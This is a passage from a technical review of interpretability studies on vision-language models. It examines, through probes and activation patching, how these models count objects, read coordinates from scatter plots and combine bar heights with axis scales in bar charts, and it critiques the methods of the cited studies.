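| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.7 | 80.1 | 62.6 | 65.6 |

The output layer multiplies the final vector by a matrix, much as a linear probe does, so retraining that layer on counting is similar to adding a probe to the model. The gains of 14 to 21 points on drawn shapes show that the final vector contains usable information about the count, even for shapes and colours outside the training set.

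The retrained models still fell well short of the nearly perfect probes, perhaps partly because the probes had an easier test. The test set repeats the same 729 layouts in 24 combinations of shape and colour, and Alghisi and colleagues trained and tested their probes on different parts of this set. Unless they kept all 24 versions of a layout in the same part, a probe could learn to recognise a layout it had seen in another shape or colour, without counting anything.

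On photographs, the gains were only 3 to 8 points. Retraining on 3,000 photographs should have helped much more if the final vector held a nearly perfect count of the objects in them. Alghisi and colleagues attribute the difference to more complex scenes and uneven training data. The count may also be much easier to decode from drawn shapes than from photographs.

Work on text suggests that the output layer is only part of the problem. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found that the directions that encode a count in Qwen3-8B are almost perpendicular to the readout directions for digits, with cosines of at most 0.032, about what random directions would give. This may be partly because Garcia's probes read the positions of the counted words, while the output layer reads the last position.

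Garcia then retrained only the readout directions for the digits 1 to 9. When the model had to choose among these digits, its accuracy at counting named things in a passage rose from 14% to 61%, and its accuracy on other tasks was as high as 100%. But when the model wrote freely, its accuracy was 0%. Retraining a small set of attention parameters instead gave 83% accuracy in free writing. So in this model, the earlier layers also have to deliver the count in a form that the output layer can read.

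### Can a probe count simple pictures by itself?

Che and colleagues object to both CountScope and the probing results of Alghisi and colleagues because a linear probe can exceed 99% accuracy on such simple pictures before the model has processed the input. When the objects are all the same size, the probe may be detecting only the total area they cover. On drawn shapes, the neural-network probes in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* often reached their best performance by the fifth or tenth layer of the vision encoder.

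PaliGemma 2 is an exception. A linear probe on its average encoder output was right only 51% of the time, but probe accuracy rose to 99% in the language layers, so those layers clearly make the count easier to decode. For most of the other models, the encoder's output was already enough to decode the count, so the objection still applies.

The accuracy of Che and colleagues' own probe also started low, but their probe averaged only the image tokens that cover objects. Adding another dot of the same size hardly changes that average, so the probe can't use the covered area as a cue. How easy the count is to decode therefore depends partly on how the experimenter combines the tokens.

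The objection applies less to probes at the last text position, because any information about the picture there must have arrived through attention. The model has at least moved information that determines the count, though that information may be the covered area or a rough impression of the scene rather than the count itself.

Sun and colleagues could check whether their probe was doing the calculation itself. In Gemma 2 2B, the digits of the two typed numbers were readable at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the sum was readable only in deep layers. A probe that could add would have found the sum at layer 5. They conclude that the probe probably refines a partial, noisy result already present in the activations. Pictures of simple shapes rarely allow this check, because the count is readable almost as soon as the objects are. The gap that Pang and colleagues found on boards beyond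 the training range has the same weakness, since the probe may be doing the calculation itself.

Videos of repeated actions avoid the problem of covered area. *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) uses four-second clips in which one change, such as a disc appearing and disappearing, repeats periodically between one and 20 times. Neither a single frame nor the clip's length reveals the count. For clips with one to six repetitions, a linear probe on the final layer of Qwen3-VL-8B was within one of the true count 94% of the time, compared with 58% for the model's own answers. Cosmos-Reason2-8B showed a similar gap, 92% against 54%.

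The gap was larger for 14 to 20 repetitions, where the probes were within one of the true count more than 90% of the time and the models never were. But the models received only 16 frames per clip, and seeing a disc appear and disappear takes at least two frames, so this many flashes cannot be counted from the frames. At these counts, the probes must rely on some other regularity, perhaps a sequence of frames that happens to be typical of each count and that they learned to match to a number by training on the labels. The clips with few repetitions are therefore better evidence that a model can represent a count it fails to report.

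## Reading coordinates from scatter plots

When models read scatter plots, they also fail to report information that a probe can decode. To say that a red star is at (3, 5), a model has to find the star, represent its position and turn that position into two numbers. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tried to find the step at which three open-weight models fail. They conclude that the vision encoder represents the coordinates correctly and that the failure occurs in the hand-off from the encoder to the language layers. Their evidence about the encoder is good, but their evidence about the hand-off is weaker because the language layers may convert a position into a form that their probes miss.

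### Five tasks on simple plots

FUGU (short for Fundamentals of Graph Understanding) is a test with 3,968 questions about 768 computer-generated scatter plots, each with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points. Both axes run from 0 to 8, and every point has whole-number coordinates. No two points in a plot share both colour and shape, so a question can refer to "the red star". To answer a question, a model has to count the points, give one point's coordinates, calculate the distance between two points, name the point with the largest or smallest value on one axis, or find the average position of all the points.

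The three models are Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, LLaVA-OneVision 7B and InternVL3 14B. Only Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention layers. InternVL3 answered 69.3% of the questions correctly, LLaVA-OneVision 55.7% and Llama 3.2 55%. All three always counted correctly when the plot had one point and never when it had 16.

### Supplying the true coordinates

The models often wrote down coordinates before answering. Llama 3.2 did so for every question about distances and averages, so misreading a point could cause errors in later steps. When Tartaglini and colleagues asked for the coordinates of every point, Llama 3.2 was 91% accurate on the simplest plots but 20% accurate on more crowded ones. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 60% on plots with two points to 20% on more crowded plots, while InternVL3's stayed close to perfect.

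The researchers then had each model continue an answer that began with either its own list of coordinates or the true one. The true coordinates substantially raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 and LLaVA-OneVision, but these two models' own coordinates helped little or lowered it. InternVL3's accuracy changed little. Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the language layers reason correctly when they have the right coordinates.

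That inference goes too far for some of the tasks. A list of true coordinates contains the answer to any question about one point's position, and the model can count the points by counting the lines. Distances have to be calculated, and Llama 3.2 got no better at them. Its answers were typically off by no more than one unit, but it sometimes gave 5 or 6 for points one unit apart. The researchers suspect that the model struggles with the squares and square roots in the distance formula. Their example prompt also tells the model to reply with only the answer, which keeps it from writing out the calculation.

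Supplying the true coordinates lowered accuracy on all four tasks in a second set of plots, which had many points (16 to 128). The models never listed coordinates unprompted on these plots. They had to judge whether a correlation was above 0.5, assign a point to one of two clusters, choose the type of curve that fits the data, or locate an outlier. People can judge such things from the overall shape of the cloud, and the models may do something similar. Working out a correlation from 128 pairs of numbers is much harder, especially without writing out the steps.

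### Patching the points in the vision encoder

Tartaglini and colleagues used activation patching inside the vision encoder to find out which parts of the image representation matter. They took two plots that differ only slightly, such as one with a star at (2, 3) and one with the star at (6, 5), and asked the same question about both. They copied vectors from one plot's run into the other's, only at the patches that contain the star in either plot, and counted a success when the model gave the answer for the plot the vectors came from.

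Copying these patches at layer 0 worked every time, for every task and model. The patches have not yet exchanged any information at that layer, and the two plots are the same everywhere else, so copying the patches is the same as replacing the receiver's picture with the donor's. The perfect score shows that the method works, but not how the encoder represents a position.

Copying only the patches with points became less effective in deeper layers, while copying all the other patches stayed about as effective or became more so. Copying the whole layer always worked better than copying either set of patches alone. The encoder thus seems to spread information about the points across the image, so that a late layer represents a star's position partly in patches that contain no star.

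In Llama 3.2, part of this decline may instead occur because the language layers receive a mixture of the two plots. The model passes them the outputs of six encoder layers, including the 4th, 8th and 16th, and a change at layer 20 does not affect those three. The whole-layer swap has the same problem, so it is a useful baseline for this model.

Information about the order of objects also spreads into the background, as the swaps of coloured squares showed. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* also describes probes trained to tell from an object's tokens whether it was first, second or third in a row. When applied to the background, the probes gave predictions that formed strips, each matching the position of the nearest object.

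### Position probes

Tartaglini and colleagues trained 16 linear probes for each layer, one for each combination of colour and shape. The probe for red stars reads the vectors of all the image patches at once. In Llama 3.2 there are 1,601 of these, each with 1,280 values, so the probe has over two million inputs:

*y* = *W* · [*h*(1), *h*(2), …, *h*(1601)] + *b*

Here *h*(*i*) is the vector of patch *i*, and *y* contains eight scores for the x-coordinate and eight for the y-coordinate. The training plots covered every x-value and y-value but only 48 of the 64 combinations, and the researchers tested the probes on the other 16. A probe that had memorised one pattern for each grid position would fail this test.

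The probes were 100% accurate in the vision encoder of all three models. In the language layers, the results differed:

- In Llama 3.2, accuracy jumped after the first cross-attention layer and continued to rise gradually, but it never reached the encoder's level.
- In LLaVA-OneVision, it dropped sharply and did not recover.
- In InternVL3, it stayed relatively high throughout.

InternVL3 also gave the most accurate coordinates. Probes for the distance between two points showed a similar gap in Llama 3.2, with perfect accuracy in the encoder and poor accuracy in the language layers.

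Tartaglini and colleagues infer that the fault must lie between the encoder and the language layers, because the encoder contains the coordinates even when the model answers wrongly, and the language layers can use coordinates that arrive as text. Tartaglini, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) repeat this conclusion in a conference abstract with the same title. The projector is probably not the cause. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) found that, in two small models, probes could solve simple tasks with circles and line charts from the image vectors both before and after the projector, although the models often answered wrongly.

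### Lost or re-encoded?

A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the language layers process the encoder's output non-linearly to extract the coordinates. If so, the drop in probe accuracy might come from this processing and would not show that the model had lost the coordinates.

The encoder probes read every image patch, while the language probes read the tokens of the task prompt. In Llama 3.2, these tokens contain no image information before the first cross-attention layer, so accuracy is inevitably low at the start. Later cross-attention layers can add more from the encoder's output, which remains available throughout. The rise in accuracy therefore shows how much image information has reached the text tokens so far, and the remaining gap between the language and encoder probes doesn't necessarily mean that information has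 been lost.

How easily a position can be decoded also depends on the design of the probe. Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to predict an image token's position from that token alone. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5, the classifiers worked in early encoder layers but mostly failed by the last ones. In the language layers, accuracy started low, rose quickly and peaked at layer 12 in LLaVA-1.5-7B and layer 7 in InternVL3.5-8B. The researchers infer that the language layers rebuild the layout of the image, partly from signals that survive in the tokens at its four corners.

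This is compatible with the perfect encoder probes on scatter plots because the two kinds of probe have different tasks. A probe that reads all the patches in a fixed order has separate weights for each place in the image, so it only has to detect which patches respond to the star. A probe that reads only one token has to get the position from that token alone. The language layers receive the tokens in order, so they can also use a token's place in the sequence to work out where it belongs in the image.

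The language layers of some models encode object positions linearly. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed objects at different positions in a four-by-four grid and averaged the activations at the object's word, such as "dog". From these averages they extracted one direction for left to right and another for top to bottom. Then, with photographs as input, they added a position code to the activations at an object's word, choosing the code most likely to reverse the model's answer. Across 11 models, the median reversal rate was nearly two thirds, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length. The codes are coarse, and telling left from right requires less precision than telling a coordinate of 3 from one of 4.

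Kang and colleagues also provide some independent support for a faulty hand-off in Llama 3.2. When this model gave a wrong answer about left and right, the position codes on the object words tended to be wrong too, so its later reasoning was consistent with those codes. Blurring the object in the picture had a similar effect whether the answer was correct or incorrect, which suggests that the encoder had detected the object in both cases. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same test suggested that the encoder was at fault. They call these diagnoses preliminary.

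Strengthening the encoder's position signal also reduces errors. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* added the probe directions for object order to every image token before the language layers. This corrected 54.5% of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors about the relative position of objects in photographs, compared with 13.1% for random directions. The position information was therefore present but apparently too weak for the language layers to use reliably. When the researchers removed the order information from the encoder's output, language layers 11 to 20 rebuilt some of it.

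In Qwen3-VL-8B, little information seems to be lost between the vision encoder and the language model. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) probed individual image tokens in diagrams of shapes joined by arrows. The probes were about as accurate at the first language layer as at the end of the encoder, and their accuracy changed little in later layers. At the text tokens, probe accuracy rose sharply where the question named the relevant shape or arrow. Yet the model identified an arrow's direction correctly only 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the difficulty there must arise when the model combines or uses the information.

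Errors can also arise well after the hand-off. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that in three models, visual evidence could be decoded from the middle layers but had little effect on the output until the final layers. In *Readout is not Recovery*, Juanico (2026) tested coordinates by having Qwen3-VL-4B draw boxes around objects in photographs. Juanico ranked the values in the model's final vector by how much they contribute to the coordinate digits. Altering the top half of these values had no harmful effect up to layer 24 of 36, but at layer 34 it cut the share of objects the model located correctly from 59% to 41%. Juanico chose the values for their effect on the output, so the late effect is partly a result of that choice.

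The hand-off explanation therefore fits Llama 3.2 fairly well, and the sharp drop in LLaVA-OneVision is compatible with both accounts. Tartaglini and colleagues patched only the vision encoder, so their interventions did not test the hand-off. One could test it by copying the vectors at the words "red star" from a run on one plot into a run on another at each language layer, and checking at which layers the reported coordinates change. If the answer followed the copied vectors at layers where the linear probe fails, the model would be using a code that the probe misses.

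### Fine-tuning on scatter plots

Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether more training would fix the problem by fine-tuning all the parameters of each model on up to 100,000 examples from all nine tasks, with varied point sizes and axis scales. Average test accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.7% for Llama 3.2, from 59.4% to 77.9% for LLaVA-OneVision and from 67.1% to 85.9% for InternVL3. They conclude that too little training is unlikely to be the only cause and that the models' architecture imposes constraints.

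The results for the five basic tasks fit poorly with a general limit on passing coordinates to the language layers. These are the percentages of correct answers before and after the training:

| Model | Count | Position | Distance | Largest or smallest | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 63.5 → 99.3 | 63.9 → 91.7 | 56.6 → 87.3 | 50.8 → 68.1 | 43.5 → 50.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 65.8 → 86.8 | 41.9 → 88.0 | 33.8 → 36.3 | 66.3 → 65.2 | 52.5 → 94.2 |
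| InternVL3 | 63.9 → 100.0 | 91.5 → 99.2 | 69.7 → 87.7 | 80.5 → 88.5 | 22.0 → 93.3 |

LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on positions more than doubled after training, so its architecture can deliver most coordinates on these plots. The remaining errors differ between models. LLaVA-OneVision was good at averages and poor at distances, while Llama 3.2 was the reverse. We would not expect a shared fault in the hand-off to produce this pattern.

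All three models also reached 98% to 99% accuracy on their training examples, far above their test scores. This gap suggests that they failed to generalise to new plots, and more varied training data might reduce it. A perfect score may not be possible on the tasks with many points, since two types of curve can fit a noisy cloud of points almost equally well. The researchers report no probes of the fine-tuned models, so it is unclear whether the training changed the hand-off or the later steps.

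Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-2B on simple synthetic images and, in one version, also trained it directly to put the correct position code on each object's word. After 3,200 steps, that version was 91% accurate on left-or-right questions about photographs, compared with 85% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Newer models

By 2025, some models could read positions from the FUGU plots almost perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-5 got every position right and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 99.6% of them, and both were more than 99% accurate at counting. But GPT-5 got only 19.7% of the average positions right. The evaluation limited each answer to 1,000 tokens, which may have cut off GPT-5's longer calculations if the limit included its hidden reasoning.

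Engineering plots are harder. In *PlotChain* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each read about 78% to 80% of the values acceptably. Newer models do better on at least one scientific plot. *Material Database Agent* (2026) compared how accurately models read five values of a material's Debye temperature, which is related to how its atoms vibrate. The average error was 3.44 for GPT-5.2, 1.27 for GPT-5.4 and 1.09 for GLM 5V Turbo, small enough to reproduce the original curve closely.

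In *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026), four of the latest models (GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8) gave image coordinates to within about one pixel, so imprecise coordinates are not an inherent limit of vision-language models. With reasoning on, however, Gemini 3.8 answered in pixels for some images and on a scale from 0 to 1,000 for others. A model can therefore locate an object correctly and still report the wrong numbers because it uses the wrong scale. FUGU's main probes could not reveal such errors, because its axes always run from 0 to 8 and each position in the picture always corresponds to the same coordinates.

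## Reading values from bar charts with different axis scales

The scatter plots that Tartaglini and colleagues probed all had the same axes. When bar charts have different axes, a bar of the same height can mean 20 on one chart and 40 on another. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026) found in *Inside VLM Chart Reading* that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B take the height of the bar and the scale of the axis from different parts of the image and combine them in the language layers. Their experiments do not establish what form the scale takes inside the models.

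### What a model has to combine

Suppose a chart has a blue bar and an orange bar in each of five categories, and the question asks for the exact value of the "Kul" bar at "Tig". The model needs the legend to find out that Kul is blue, the labels under the chart to find Tig, the top of the blue bar there, and the numbers on the vertical axis. If the axis starts at zero, then:

value = (height in tick intervals) × (value of one interval)

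A bar that reaches the fourth tick has the value 20 if the ticks are 5 apart. Niu and colleagues drew 500 charts with one to three series, four to six categories and an axis from 0 to at most 60, and asked about every bar, which gave 5,932 questions. They used meaningless names like Kul and Tig so that the models couldn't guess a value from general knowledge. Many bars end between two ticks, so the models also have to estimate how far above the lower tick the bar reaches.

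Qwen2.5-VL-7B received each chart at 1,344 pixels on a side (2,304 image tokens), while InternVL3.5-8B received it at 448 pixels (256 tokens). Both answered more than 97% of the questions correctly.

### Pairs of charts with one difference

The researchers then made a second version of each chart with one change that alters the right answer. They moved the top of the bar by one tick interval, swapped two entries in the legend, swapped two category labels, or doubled every number on the axis and left the bars as they were. These are the percentages of pairs in which a model read both charts correctly:

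| Change | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bar height | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Legend entries | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| Category labels | 95.5% | 95.1% |
| Axis numbers doubled | 72.0% | 85.0% |

When the researchers changed something irrelevant to the question, such as the height of another bar, a model's answer went from right to wrong or from wrong to right in fewer than 1% of pairs.

Doubling the axis caused by far the most errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B misread 1,516 doubled charts whose original versions it had read correctly, and the reverse happened only twice. This is probably partly because a doubled axis requires more precision. The plotting area takes up 70% of the picture's height, so in Qwen's pictures one unit is about 16 pixels high if the axis ends at 60, but only about 8 if it ends at 120. The model then has to locate the top of the bar twice as precisely to give the exact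 whole number. Precision can't explain everything, because InternVL3.5-8B made fewer errors on its smaller pictures, where one unit is only 2.6 pixels high if the axis ends at 120.

The researchers ran their interventions only on pairs that both models had read correctly. That left only 63% of the pairs for the axis change, compared with about 90% for the other three changes.

### Normalized restoration

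To measure the effect of a patch, Niu and colleagues compare the scores of two numbers, the right answer for the donor chart and the right answer for the receiver chart. The score *S* of a number is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so for a model that writes one digit at a time, both digits count. The margin is the difference between the two scores:

*M* = *S*(donor's answer) − *S*(receiver's answer)

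They calculate this margin in the donor run, in the receiver run, and in the receiver run after the patch. Normalized restoration, *R*, measures how far the patch moves the margin from its value in the receiver run to its value in the donor run:

*R* = (*M*(patched) − *M*(receiver)) / (*M*(donor) − *M*(receiver))

Suppose the bar is at 25 in the donor chart and at 20 in the receiver chart. In the donor run, the margin is 6, which makes 25 about 400 times as probable as 20. In the receiver run, the margin is −4, which makes 20 about 55 times as probable as 25. If a patch raises the receiver's margin to 4, then:

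*R* = (4 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 8 / 10 = 0.8

An *R* of 0 means that the patch had no effect on the preference between the two numbers, and an *R* of 1 means that the preference is as strong as in the donor run. With the margins in this example, the two numbers are equally probable at an *R* of 0.4, so 20 would still be more probable after a patch with a lower score. The score depends only on these two numbers, so it would not show whether the patch had made 23 the most probable answer.

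### The top of the bar and its body

For the pairs that differ in bar height, the researchers copied image tokens from the donor run at the point where the tokens enter the language layers. They used the same 500 pairs each time and varied only which region they copied. The regions included the strip by which the two bars differ and the part that both bars share.

| Region copied | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: *R* | Tokens copied | InternVL3.5-8B: *R* | Tokens copied |
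|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strip at the top of the bar | 0.783 | 21.8 | 0.936 | 5.3 |
| Shared body of the bar | 0.328 | 53.2 | 0.490 | 11.1 |

Copying the strip restored much more of the donor's answer with fewer than half as many tokens. On average, it had 86% of the effect of copying the whole bar in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 94% in InternVL3.5-8B.

In these bar charts, most of the information about a bar's height is still at the top of the bar when the vision encoder has finished. The strip should have some advantage because the two pictures differ only there, but the encoder could have spread the information across the picture before the language layers received it, as it seems to do with positions in scatter plots.

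Copying the tokens of the shared body still restored about a third to a half of the preference, even though the body has the same pixels in both charts. Some of this effect must come from the encoder, which lets patches exchange information. The method may also contribute, because the researchers copied every token that overlaps the body by even one pixel, and a token at the upper edge can include part of the strip. Edge tokens make up a larger share of the body in InternVL3.5-8B's coarser grid, and the body's effect was larger in that model.

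### How long each region affects the answer

Niu and colleagues repeated the patches at every language layer. A region's effect falls once later positions have picked up its information. They summarize this decline with a half-life, the first layer at which a region's average effect is at most half its starting value.

In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 language layers, the half-life was around layer 16 or 17 for the bar regions and layer 22 for the axis region. Che and colleagues found that information about the number of dots starts to leave this model's image tokens at about layer 15, so information about bar height may leave them at a similar depth. In InternVL3.5-8B, which has 36 layers, the half-lives were layer 24 for the bar and layer 23 for the axis.

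Qwen2.5-VL-7B shows a gap between height and scale, which is consistent with a model that first measures the bar and then applies the scale. InternVL3.5-8B shows no such gap, so Niu and colleagues don't claim that models generally work in this order.

The legend lost its effect earlier than the bar did in both models. Averaged over all layers, the top of the bar kept 17 percentage points more of its starting effect than the legend did in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 26 points more in InternVL3.5-8B. This order makes sense, because the model needs the colour from the legend before it can read the correct bar.

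The two models have similar average curves, with a correlation of 0.95 for the top of the bar and 0.80 for the axis. The effects of the same patch on individual charts are much less similar between the models, with a correlation of 0.37 for the top of the bar and 0.17 for the axis. The average curves therefore don't reliably show how a model reads any one chart.

### From the legend to the series name in the question

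After the legend region has lost its effect, its information must be somewhere else. To find it, the researchers used pairs of charts with swapped legends. In the donor chart, Kul is blue, and in the receiver chart, Kul is orange, so the same question refers to different bars. They copied activations from the donor run into the receiver run at different positions and layers:

- In the early layers, copying the legend region had the strongest effect.
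- In the middle layers, copying the tokens of the word "Kul" in the question had a substantial effect.
- In the late layers, copying the last position worked best.
- Copying the bars themselves had little effect in any layer.

This sequence suggests that the legend's information moves to the series name in the question and then to the last position. But the same sequence would appear if the last position took the information directly from the legend and the series name merely held a copy that the model could use. Niu and colleagues tested between these explanations with two interventions in the same run. They started with the receiver chart, in which Kul is orange, and restored the donor's legend tokens in one layer. In a later layer, they reset the "Kul" tokens to their values from the unpatched receiver run. If the restored legend affects the answer through the "Kul" tokens, the reset should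 undo some of the restoration's effect.

They chose the two layers for each model on 100 pairs and measured the effect on 400 others, made from different charts. These are the values of *R* after each reset:

| Tokens reset after restoring the legend | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.967 | 0.910 |
| Series name in the question | 0.541 | 0.701 |
| Category name in the question | 0.932 | 0.909 |
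| Bars at the category in question | 0.967 | 0.909 |

Resetting the series name removed 44% of the restored preference in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 23% in InternVL3.5-8B, while the other resets had almost no effect. So at least part of the legend's effect on the answer passes through the series name. The tokens of "Kul" may encode the colour blue, which later layers use to find the bar. But the experiment doesn't identify what the tokens encode, and the bar's position in its group, such as "the left one", would also fit the results.

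The share of the effect that takes this route is harder to estimate. The drop may understate it, because information may have left the series name before the reset or returned to it afterwards. It may also be too large, because the reset tokens come from a run in which Kul is orange, so besides removing the donor's information they may push the model towards the wrong bar.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* that the route depends on the task. They compared a direct route, in which the last position reads the image tokens, with a route through the words of the question. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the key tests on other models, including InternVL3.5. For pairs of pictures with the same question, they replaced all the text tokens in every layer with those from the model's run on the other picture,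 then checked which picture the answer matched. When the model had to name a drawn shape, the answer always followed the image tokens. When it had to give the position of one shape relative to another, the answer followed the text tokens 98% of the time. Finding a bar through a legend also requires linking two things in the picture, so a route through the question is plausible there too.

Salazar and colleagues also found that a model can switch routes when an intervention blocks one. The model normally names objects by having the last position attend to the image, but blocking that attention did not lower its accuracy. The legend test avoids this problem because it replaces information and leaves every connection open. But it measures the route of a legend that the researchers inserted partway through the run, and even the kind of picture can change the route. When Salazar and colleagues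 asked where an object was in the picture, the model used the direct route on drawn shapes and mostly the text route on photographs.

### Height from one chart, scale from another

Niu and colleagues next asked whether a model can combine a bar height and an axis scale that it never saw together. Each test used four charts. For example:

| | Ticks 5 apart | Ticks 10 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Bar reaches the fourth tick | 20 | 40 |
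| Bar reaches the fifth tick | 25 | 50 |

Suppose the receiver is the chart with the answer 20. The researchers copied the tokens of the bar from the chart with the answer 25, and the tokens of the axis from the chart with the answer 40. The right answer for this combination is 50, which neither donor chart shows. They also copied each part alone, and both parts together from the chart whose answer is 50. They scored the four numbers 20, 25, 40 and 50 and counted a success when the predicted one had the highest score:

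| Tokens copied into the chart showing 20 | Predicted answer | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar from the chart showing 25 | 25 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Axis from the chart showing 40 | 40 | 99.4% | 100% |
| Bar from 25, axis from 40 | 50 | 90.8% | 99.6% |
| Bar and axis from the chart showing 50 | 50 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The percentages cover 500 such sets of charts with different numbers, and each of the four charts served as the receiver equally often.

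Copying only the axis gives the clearest evidence that the language layers receive the bar's height and the axis scale separately and then combine them. It changed the answer to 40 nearly every time, which should not have happened if the vision encoder had already stored the number 20 in the bar's tokens. The test with two donors shows that the height and the scale can come from different runs.

Copying tokens as they enter the language layers is close to pasting part of one picture into another, so the model should read the result as an ordinary chart if the encoder keeps the bar and axis fairly independent. They are less independent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B than in InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen chose 50 in 90.8% of cases with two donors and 99.6% with one. Its normalized restoration was 0.803 with two donors and 0.867 with one, while InternVL scored 0.977 in both cases. Perhaps Qwen's encoder adds a little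 information about the axis to the bar's tokens, which would then conflict with an axis from another chart.

The success rates do not measure how often the models would write 50, because the researchers scored only 20, 25, 40 and 50, the right answers for the four charts. A model that adds the two changes instead of multiplying them would get 20 + 5 + 20 = 45. Since 45 was not a candidate, such a model could still count as a success if it scored 50 above the other three. Letting the models answer freely would show how often they write 50.

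### A scale or a set of nearby numbers

A model that represents the axis scale abstractly would encode something like "one interval is worth 10" in its activations and use it for any bar. The recombination experiment is compatible with this, but the researchers copied a whole region of the picture, which contains every number on the axis. A model could get the same answers without a general scale by finding the axis numbers closest to the top of the bar, say 40 and 50, and estimating a value between them.

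To test whether a model uses a general scale or only the axis numbers near the top of the bar, an experimenter could copy activations from a chart with a different scale, but only for the axis numbers far from the top. The model's answer might change if it uses a general scale, but should not if it uses nearby numbers. The experimenter could also copy the axis activations while the model works out the difference between two bars. If the same activations changed the difference in the right proportion, the model would be reusing its scale for a second task.

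It is also uncertain where the scale information lies in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the researchers copied slightly larger areas around each region, normalized restoration rose by 0.175 for the axis, the largest increase for any region, and by only 0.013 for the legend. The tokens beside the axis numbers therefore seem to contain some of the scale information, perhaps because the encoder spreads it there.

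Every scale change in these experiments was a doubling or a halving, and every axis started at zero. A model might treat these as special cases, for example by reading the usual value and doubling it. Changing the interval from 5 to 7 would be a harder test.

### Charts that models misread

Niu and colleagues wanted to study how models reach correct answers internally, so they excluded many charts. They generated 10,000 sets of four charts for the recombination experiment and drew the 500 tested sets from the 4,903 in which both models read all four charts correctly. The results are therefore of little use for explaining why models misread an axis.

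*Encoded but Not Routed* (Kumar, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes cases where the models answer wrongly. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and InternVL3-8B a claim from a scientific paper with either a table or a chart of the same data, and asked whether the data support the claim. They also trained probes to predict the correct verdict. On plain bar charts, a probe that read the average of all token positions in InternVL3-8B was 82.7% accurate, while the model's own verdicts were 56.2% accurate. Probes at the last position did much worse on charts than probes on the average, and the researchers conclude that information from the chart fails to reach the position where the model answers.

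The two model families also differed in how much they attended to the image. In the final layer of the Qwen models, the last position gave image tokens only 4% to 11% of the attention they would get from an even spread over the input. InternVL3-8B gave image tokens close to an even share through most of its layers but still made mistakes. Asking the models to describe the chart first raised InternVL3-8B's score by 4.6 points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 13.5 points.

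This evidence is weaker than a patching result. The study has only 162 different claims, and Kumar and colleagues used the test data to choose the best layer for each probe. They checked that the claim's wording alone did not reveal the verdict, but that does not rule out cues in the charts. The probes also predict a verdict, such as "supported", rather than a number, so they don't show that the model read the bars correctly.

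*Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports an experiment that divided bar charts into 144 regions, covered one region at a time with the background colour and measured how the models' output changed. The models often relied on the right bar and on the axis but still gave the wrong value, especially when the chart had no numbers printed on the bars. They apparently found the relevant parts of the chart but failed to convert the bar's height into a number.

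### Axes that do not start at zero

If an axis starts at 15 instead of zero, multiplying the height by the value of an interval no longer gives the right answer. The model also has to add the starting value:

value = (lowest number on the axis) + (height in tick intervals) × (value of one interval)

If a bar chart's axis starts at 15 and its ticks are 5 apart, a bar four intervals tall has the value 15 + 4 × 5 = 35. Studies of axes that do not start at zero have mostly measured models' answers rather than their activations, so they show which axes cause errors but not where in the model the errors arise.

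Song, Efat and Tavanapong (2026), in *Assessing Y-Axis Influence*, asked models to turn charts into tables. They drew the same data with different vertical axes and scored each value by its distance from the true one. An exact value scores 100, and a value that is off by a fifth of a tick interval or more scores 0. In one version of the test, they also listed the axis numbers in the prompt. The table shows the average scores for the open-weight Pixtral-12B and for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash:

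| Axis | Pixtral-12B | Pixtral-12B, axis numbers in prompt | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash, axis numbers in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at zero | 67.9 | 76.6 | 83.0 | 83.8 |
| Starts above zero | 42.4 | 49.5 | 80.2 | 79.7 |
| Starts below zero | 11.2 | 14.9 | 71.7 | 74.4 |
| Ends twice as high, same data | 31.6 | 37.0 | 44.3 | 49.9 |
| Only three ticks | 29.2 | 44.1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
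| Abbreviated numbers such as 5K | 32.1 | 58.7 | 46.5 | 61.3 |

Listing the axis numbers in the prompt helped both models most when the chart abbreviated them, so part of the difficulty with abbreviated numbers lies in reading the labels. It helped much less when the axis started above zero. Pixtral-12B scored 25 points lower on these charts than on charts whose axes start at zero, and 27 points lower when the prompt listed the numbers, so misreading the labels can't be the main reason for the gap. The model probably had trouble converting a position into a value when the bottom of the axis wasn't zero, which the charts of Niu and colleagues never required.

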